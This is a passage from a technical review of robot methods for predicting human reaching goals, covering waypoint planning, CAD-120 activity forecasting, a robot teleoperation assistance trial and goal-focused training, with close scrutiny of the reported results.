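Here s_w is the waypoint, and training learns a single matrix M_w for all waypoints. In the backward recursion, a step with a waypoint adds M_w to D and subtracts 2 M_w s_w from h. The rest of the recursion stays the same, the policy is still Gaussian, and computing time is still proportional to the length of the movement. Training also matches the second moments of the deviations from the waypoints, and it remains convex.

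A small example shows what M_w does. Suppose a hand has two steps left and a jug stands in its way. The hand's sideways position starts at 0 and should end near 0, with the same costs as in the earlier example. Without a waypoint, the mean path stays at 0 and hits the jug. Adding a waypoint 6 cm to the side after the first step, with a weight of 1, moves the mean path to 3.3 cm with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. A weight of 10 moves it to 5.5 cm with a standard deviation of 0.2 cm. The waypoint moves the hand aside but doesn't guarantee that it clears the jug, because the cost doesn't include the jug.

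Byravan, Monfort and colleagues introduced the planner in *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation* (2015). Methods that approximate the cost around a reference path can learn from a demonstration by using it as the reference, but they may lack a good starting path in a new scene. Byravan and colleagues used inverse optimal control to find one.

For the waypoint tests, the planner searched a graph of 210,000 arm postures, each linked to its 15 nearest neighbours. A grid that divided the range of each of the seven joints into 20 would have 1.28 billion cells, so the graph covers the space very thinly. The planner scored routes on 95 features, such as the distance to objects and the hand's position relative to the target. It learned the feature weights by the same maximum entropy principle that Ziebart and colleagues had applied to taxi routes.

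Monfort tested the combination on a Barrett Whole Arm Manipulator, a robot arm with seven joints. The state contained the angle, velocity and acceleration of every joint plus the constant 1, and the action was the seven joint velocities. The tasks were to approach an object from the right, to approach it from the left, and to carry a can of liquid without spilling. For each task, four people each gave 16 demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand, with different starting positions, goals and obstacles. Two of the four had never used the arm before.

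Training used 70% of the demonstrations. The tests ran in a simulator on the withheld scenes and on 20 randomly generated scenes per run, and the results were averaged over six runs. A path succeeded if it hit nothing and met the criterion for its task. On the withheld scenes, an approach had to stay on the correct side during its final quarter at least as much as the demonstration did, and the can had to tilt less than in the demonstration. The random scenes had no demonstrations to compare against, so their criteria were similar but had thresholds fixed in advance.

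| Task | Scenes | No collision (%) | Criterion met (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach from right | Withheld | 93 | 96 | 90 |
| Approach from right | Random | 96 | 99 | 96 |
| Approach from left | Withheld | 98 | 91 | 88 |
| Approach from left | Random | 90 | 93 | 86 |
| Carry can | Withheld | 92 | 70 | 66 |
| Carry can | Random | 95 | 58 | 58 |

The arm avoided obstacles about equally well in all three tasks, but it often tilted the can too far. Monfort attributed this mainly to the sparse graph, in which even the nearest postures differed in tilt by more than the small changes a person makes when carrying a can. The linear-quadratic step partly corrected this, raising the success rate on the withheld can scenes from 45% to 66%. This is the clearest evidence for the waypoint model, because the results for the approach tasks include no similar comparison.

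These figures measure how well a robot generates its own motion, not how well the model predicts a person's goal. A forecaster would need a separate route to every candidate goal, and more than one route to a goal if the person could pass an obstacle on either side. The planner would have to supply these routes while the person's hand was already moving.

### Unknown states and changing goals

Lian, Xue and Nguyen (2025), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Control with Unknown States*, reconstruct an expert's cost weights and control policy without access to the states. They still assume that the expert minimises a cost and that the learner can record the expert's actions, though Straub and colleagues reject the second assumption for human movement. They also replace random noise with an opponent that chooses the worst possible disturbance, and the expert's controller limits the damage.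 This model suits controllers designed to withstand disturbances better than it suits human reaching.

A more common problem for a robot working beside people is that they change their minds. The goal posterior multiplies the evidence from every step since the movement began, so early evidence keeps its full weight. In the two-goal example with a shared deadline, the first two steps favoured the far goal by about 1,100 to 1, before the distance prior was applied. If the person then turned back toward the near goal, the later steps would have to outweigh that early evidence.

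*Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) allows the goal to change during the movement. The method keeps only a window of recent observations. At each step it starts from the oldest state in the window, calculates the best path to the currently estimated goal, and compares the predicted present position with the observed one. It then uses the difference to correct the estimates of the goal, the cost weights and any unknown physical quantities, such as the mass of a drone. The correction has the same form as a Kalman filter, with the unknown parameters in place of the state. A longer window filters out more noise but adapts more slowly to a new goal.

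Zhou and colleagues keep the division into a running cost and a final cost, the fixed end time, and low-noise measurements of the full state. They drop the linear dynamics, the quadratic cost and the list of candidate goals. They also replace the random policy with the assumption that the agent moves optimally toward its current goal, so only the measurements are noisy. They rely on earlier work showing that, under certain technical conditions, the estimates converge to the true values if they start close enough. That work assumed a fixed goal, so its result does not by itself cover an agent that changes its goal. They tested the method in simulation and on a real quadrotor drone, whose movements are likely to be closer to optimal than a person's.

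Their method estimates the goal as a point in continuous space. This helps when nobody can list the possible destinations in advance, as with a drone in open air. But on a crowded table, the estimate could fall halfway between the cup and the bowl, whereas the goal posterior would give each object its own probability.

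## Tests on recorded hand movements and with live robot operators

Monfort and colleagues tested their method on the Cornell Activity Dataset (CAD-120), a set of 120 depth-camera videos of household tasks. Koppula, Gupta and Saxena describe the dataset in *Learning Human Activities and Object Affordances from RGB-D Videos* (2012). They filmed four people doing ten tasks, such as making cereal or taking medicine, and each person did every task three times. The instructions were brief, so people varied the order of the steps and the way they did them. The researchers divided each video into segments and gave each one of ten labels: reaching, moving, pouring, eating, drinking, opening, placing, closing, scrubbing or "null", which covers movements such as drawing the hand back.

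The CAD-120 recordings are simpler than real kitchen activity. According to *Learning Structured Representations of Visual Scenes* (2022), the people in them do only one of these things at a time, partly because they were filmed under controlled laboratory conditions.

Before their test, Monfort and colleagues dropped the null class because it has no goal. They merged each moving segment with the one after it, because the destination of a moving cup depends on whether the person is about to drink from it or put it down. They also separated opening a microwave from opening a jar. These changes left nine classes. They trained on 90% of the sequences and tested on a random 10%, which gave 63 test trajectories.

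### Accuracy during the movement

Their main measure was log-loss, based on the probability that a forecast gave to the true goal, activity and duration. They scored the distance prior alone, a prior based on the previous two activities, and the two combined. They then scored the learned model without a prior and with each of these priors. The activity prior alone had a log-loss of 4.54, which corresponds to giving the true outcome a probability of about 1%. The learned model with both priors did best.

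The full model beat the combined priors, so the motion seen so far must have carried information that the hand's position and the previous activities did not. Monfort and colleagues also list a rule that extends the observed path and picks the nearest target, but they leave it out of their plots. That rule would have been a harder baseline to beat, since it uses the motion without learning a cost function.

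They also measured how often the most probable answer was right, both when the method was given the true boundaries between activities and when it had to infer them.

| Part of movement seen | Boundaries known (%) | Boundaries unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.9 | 66.7 |
| 40% | 82.5 | 69.8 |
| 60% | 84.1 | 76.1 |
| 80% | 90.4 | 77.8 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

Each trajectory accounts for 1.6 percentage points, so the rise from 80.9% to 84.1% means two more correct predictions. The sampling error on each figure is about five points. The high early accuracy is also partly due to context, because the method ruled out activities that did not fit what the hand was holding.

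The perfect scores at the end of the movement are weak evidence of predictive skill, because a finished movement largely reveals its goal. By then the hand has arrived, the distance prior strongly favours the right object, and the release of an object marks the end of placing. With unknown boundaries, the method corrected all 14 remaining errors during the last fifth of the movement. Placing was an even easier test, because no object marks where a person will put something down, so Monfort and colleagues used the true endpoint of the hand's path as the target. The earlier rows of the table are more informative for a robot that has to act before the hand arrives.

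### The comparison with ATCRF

*Anticipating Human Activities using Object Affordances for Reactive Robotic Response* (Koppula and Saxena, 2013) had already used CAD-120 to predict what people would do next. Its method, the anticipatory temporal conditional random field (ATCRF), models how activities depend on the uses of nearby objects. For people not in the training data, one of the method's top three predictions was correct 75.4% of the time one second ahead and 58.1% ten seconds ahead.

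Monfort and colleagues give ATCRF's accuracy on whole sequences as 86.0% with known boundaries and 68.2% without them, and their own method's as 100% in both cases. They describe their results after 40% of the movement as comparable to ATCRF's after the whole movement.

However, the two figures appear to belong to a different model. They match the results, including the standard errors, that Koppula, Gupta and Saxena published in 2012 for a model that labels activities without anticipating them. Koppula and Saxena write that anticipation improved on the best detection results of the time, so ATCRF's figures should be higher.

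The comparison would be uneven even if it were labeled correctly. The 2012 model had to choose among all ten original classes, and Koppula, Gupta and Saxena always tested it on a person absent from the training data. The 2015 test split the data randomly, so the training examples could include a test person's other attempts at the same task.

Merging the moving segments also removed a boundary that is hard to find. A much newer network, from *Geometric Visual Fusion Graph Neural Networks for Multi-Person Human-Object Interaction Recognition* (2025), still labels part of a moving segment as placing, because one runs smoothly into the other. Monfort and colleagues acknowledge that they modified the data and ATCRF's developers did not. They argue that merging made the first half of each movement more ambiguous, since many activities now began in a similar way. That is a reasonable point about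 their early results, but it does not make the comparison on whole sequences fair.

Newer methods have raised the scores on the original classes. Papers on these methods usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). With known boundaries, the network in *Spatio-Temporal Interaction Graph Parsing Networks for Human-Object Interaction Recognition* (2021) scored 91.9% for naming the current activity and 81.1% for predicting the next one. The same paper lists ATCRF at 80.4% and 37.9%. The 80.4% matches the F1 score calculated from the 2012 model's precision of 84.2% and recall of 76.9%, so the confusion between the two models seems to have continued after the 2015 paper.

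When segment boundaries were not given, the 2025 network scored 89.9% if a predicted segment had to overlap the true one by at least 10%, and 76.7% if it had to overlap by at least half. ATCRF scored 72.0% and 53.5%. The tests used people who were not in the training data. They do not show whether the newer network would do better than the linear-quadratic method early in a reach, because the network processes each video both forwards and backwards and so uses later parts of the video to label each moment.

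### Speed

For practical purposes, the 2015 timings resolve the complaint by Ahmad and colleagues about how much computation the earlier cursor method needed. On an ordinary Intel processor, the hand-movement method made its predictions for all 63 test trajectories in 1.052 seconds, about 17 milliseconds each. Training all nine classes in parallel took less than an hour. The predictions started from tracked positions of the hand and the objects, so a working robot would need extra time to extract these from the camera's images.

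Monfort and colleagues convert the timing into more than 1,000 target inferences per second. This requires at least 17 inferences per trajectory, which is plausible for a method that updates its forecast as the hand moves. They also write that this rate is many orders of magnitude higher than ATCRF's. The 2012 model labelled 74.9 frames per second, or 16 including the time to compute its inputs. If labelling a frame is roughly equivalent to making an inference, the gap is a factor of between 13 and 60. ATCRF does more work than the 2012 model and may be slower, but these figures do not support a gap of many orders of magnitude.

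The complaint was also relative, and the simple cursor rules still need less training and computation. Choosing the nearest button requires no recordings, and the rules that Ahmad and colleagues tested each had at most two parameters that affected the choice. By contrast, the 2025 network has 130 million parameters and takes 119 milliseconds per frame on videos of three people, which is too slow for a camera that records 30 frames per second.

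### A trial with robot operators

In 2017, Schultz and colleagues tested whether the predictions help people control a robot. Operators stood in front of a Microsoft Kinect depth camera and moved their arms to steer the arms of a Baxter, a two-armed research robot. A linear formula converted the operator's tracked skeleton into joint angles for the robot. The angles were typically off by about 11 degrees per joint, so the robot followed the operator only roughly and there was room for a computer to help.

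Ten balls, each about 10 cm across, hung around the robot, five for each arm. None was in a position from the model's training data. A screen showed the operator which ball to reach. The operator then had 15 seconds to bring the tip of the robot's arm within 13 cm of the ball and keep it there for two seconds.

The assistance blended two sets of joint angles, the operator's and those that would bring the arm to the most probable ball. For example, if the operator's command for a joint is 40 degrees, the assisting angle is 50 degrees and the operator has 70% of the weight, the joint moves to 43 degrees. Schultz and colleagues compared three rules for setting the weight:

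- With no assistance, the operator had full control throughout.
- With step assistance, the operator's weight dropped to a fixed lower value once the probability of the leading ball passed a threshold.
- With sigmoid assistance, the operator's weight fell smoothly as that probability rose.

The operator's input always had enough weight to correct a wrong prediction. Assistance began only after the arm's tip had travelled 60 cm, because the model needs some movement to base a prediction on.

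Eighteen operators reached for each of the ten balls twice under each rule, for a total of 1,080 reaches. The order of the rules was random, and the operators did not know which one was active. Compared with no assistance, sigmoid assistance saved an average of 2.1 seconds and 0.47 metres of arm travel per reach, and step assistance saved 1.3 seconds and 0.29 metres. All these differences were statistically significant, and both kinds of assistance helped on average for every ball.

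A reach that timed out counted as 15 seconds, so if more reaches timed out without assistance, the true time saving was larger than measured. Sigmoid assistance was also 0.8 seconds faster than step assistance, but the two rules differed in how much help they gave as well as in how they changed it, so the trial does not show that smooth blending caused the difference.

No group of reaches used the distance prior alone, so the trial shows that assistance helped, but not that the learned cost function was necessary. A robot that simply nudged its arm toward the nearest ball might have saved as much time.

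Schultz and colleagues anticipated this objection and compared, for every reach, the probability that the full model gave to the correct ball with the probability from the distance prior. The two were often very similar but sometimes differed by 0.1 to 0.7. The researchers conclude that the learned model adds information. The comparison shows that the model changes the predictions, but the effect on the operator is harder to infer, because the assistance depends only on which ball is most probable and on its probability.

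The model observed the robot's arm while the assistance was moving it toward the most probable ball, so that motion counted as new evidence for the same ball. This could strengthen a correct prediction, but it could also prolong a wrong one until the operator pulled the arm away.

### Training for the goal instead of the path

In 2019, Gaurav and Ziebart proposed a different way to train the model and tested it on the reaches from this trial. They argued that the existing training had the wrong objective because it rewards fitting the recorded paths closely rather than assigning a high probability to the true goal. Describing hand movement better in general may not improve predictions of whether a hand is reaching for the cup or the bowl.

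The two objectives can also conflict. In the worked example with two goals, doubling both costs made the far goal more probable and reduced the variance of the predicted steps without changing their average. If the far goal is the right one, training to predict the goal favours this change, even if real steps vary more than the model then predicts.

Gaurav and Ziebart therefore maximise the probability of the true goal directly. The gradient, which tells the computer how to change each weight, takes three steps to calculate:

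1. For each candidate goal, add the squares and products from the observed part of the movement to those the model expects for the rest of the way.
2. Subtract that total from what the model expects for a complete movement from the start to the same goal.
3. Take the result for the true goal and subtract the average over all candidates, weighted by their current probabilities.

Anything that affects all the goals equally cancels in the last step, so training concentrates on the differences between them. When the true goal already has a probability of one, the gradient is zero and the weights don't change.

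The new objective is no longer convex. It subtracts the logarithm of a sum over all the goals, which can create several local optima. Gaurav and Ziebart recommend starting from the weights that the old training produces, so that the new training can only improve the goal probabilities on the training data. They also tried starting from zero and from random values, and all three starts led to very similar weights. The model also no longer has to reproduce the second moments of the recordings, so its forecasts of the path itself may get worse, but they do not measure this effect.

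The table gives their accuracy on the pointing data. Both learned models used the distance prior.

| Part of movement seen | Nearest ball (%) | Trained on paths (%) | Trained on goals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.4 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 40% | 28.6 | 28.6 | 35.7 |
| 60% | 58.6 | 64.3 | 92.8 |
| 80% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With five balls per arm, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The new training helped little in the first two fifths of the movement, and there was no room for improvement in the last fifth. It helped mainly in between, when a robot could still use the prediction. Accuracy there rose from 64.3% to 92.8%.

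The size of the gain is less certain than it looks in the table. Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of one fourteenth, so the test may have used as few as 14 of the 1,080 reaches. If so, the improvement at 60% is from nine correct answers to thirteen. Two thirds of all the reaches were assisted, so the old model's predictions had already influenced some of the paths.

The 58.6% accuracy reported for choosing the nearest ball may be a misprint for 78.6%. It is the only accuracy that is not a multiple of one fourteenth, whereas 78.6% is eleven fourteenths. For every other accuracy below 100%, Gaurav and Ziebart report a recall of half the accuracy, and the recall here is 39.3%, half of 78.6%. If 78.6% is correct, choosing the nearest ball was more accurate at this point than the model trained on paths.

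On CAD-120, Gaurav and Ziebart report accuracies of 81.8%, 86.4%, 90.1% and 100% after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the movement. Their figures for the old training are all identical to those in the 2015 paper, including precision and recall, so they appear not to have run the old model on their new test set. The 81.8% figure supports this, because a single test on the original 63 trajectories could not have produced it. With 63 trajectories, 51 correct answers give just under 81% and 52 give 82.5%.

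The classes seem to differ too. Gaurav and Ziebart say they dropped the null class, but do not mention merging the moving segments or splitting the opening ones. They also took the last point of each path as its goal. The improvement on CAD-120 could therefore come from the data as well as the training. It also does not extend to every measure. After two fifths of the movement, recall was 81.0% with the new training, compared with 91.4% in the old row.

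### What recordings and live trials can test

Because recorded movements give every predictor the same input, Monfort and colleagues could separate the contribution of the learned cost function from that of the priors. But a person in a recording cannot respond to a predictor's mistake. In the live trial, an operator whose arm drifted toward the wrong ball had to pull it back, and the lost time counted against the assistance. The trial therefore measured the net benefit to the operator, which an accuracy score cannot do. Because it tested only one predictor, it could not show how much of that benefit came from distance and how much from the learned cost.

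The 2019 pointing results come closest to filling that gap, because they compare the nearest-ball rule with a model trained on paths, like the one in the trial, using reaches from the trial itself. The learned model was ahead by seven points after a fifth of the movement and level after two fifths. After three fifths it was either six points ahead or fourteen behind, depending on which figure is the misprint. This fits with the probability comparison by Schultz and colleagues, which found that the learned model and the distance prior give similar predictions much of the time. Distance alone could plausibly have produced a large part of the 2.1-second saving. A fourth group of reaches, with assistance based only on distance, would have measured how much.
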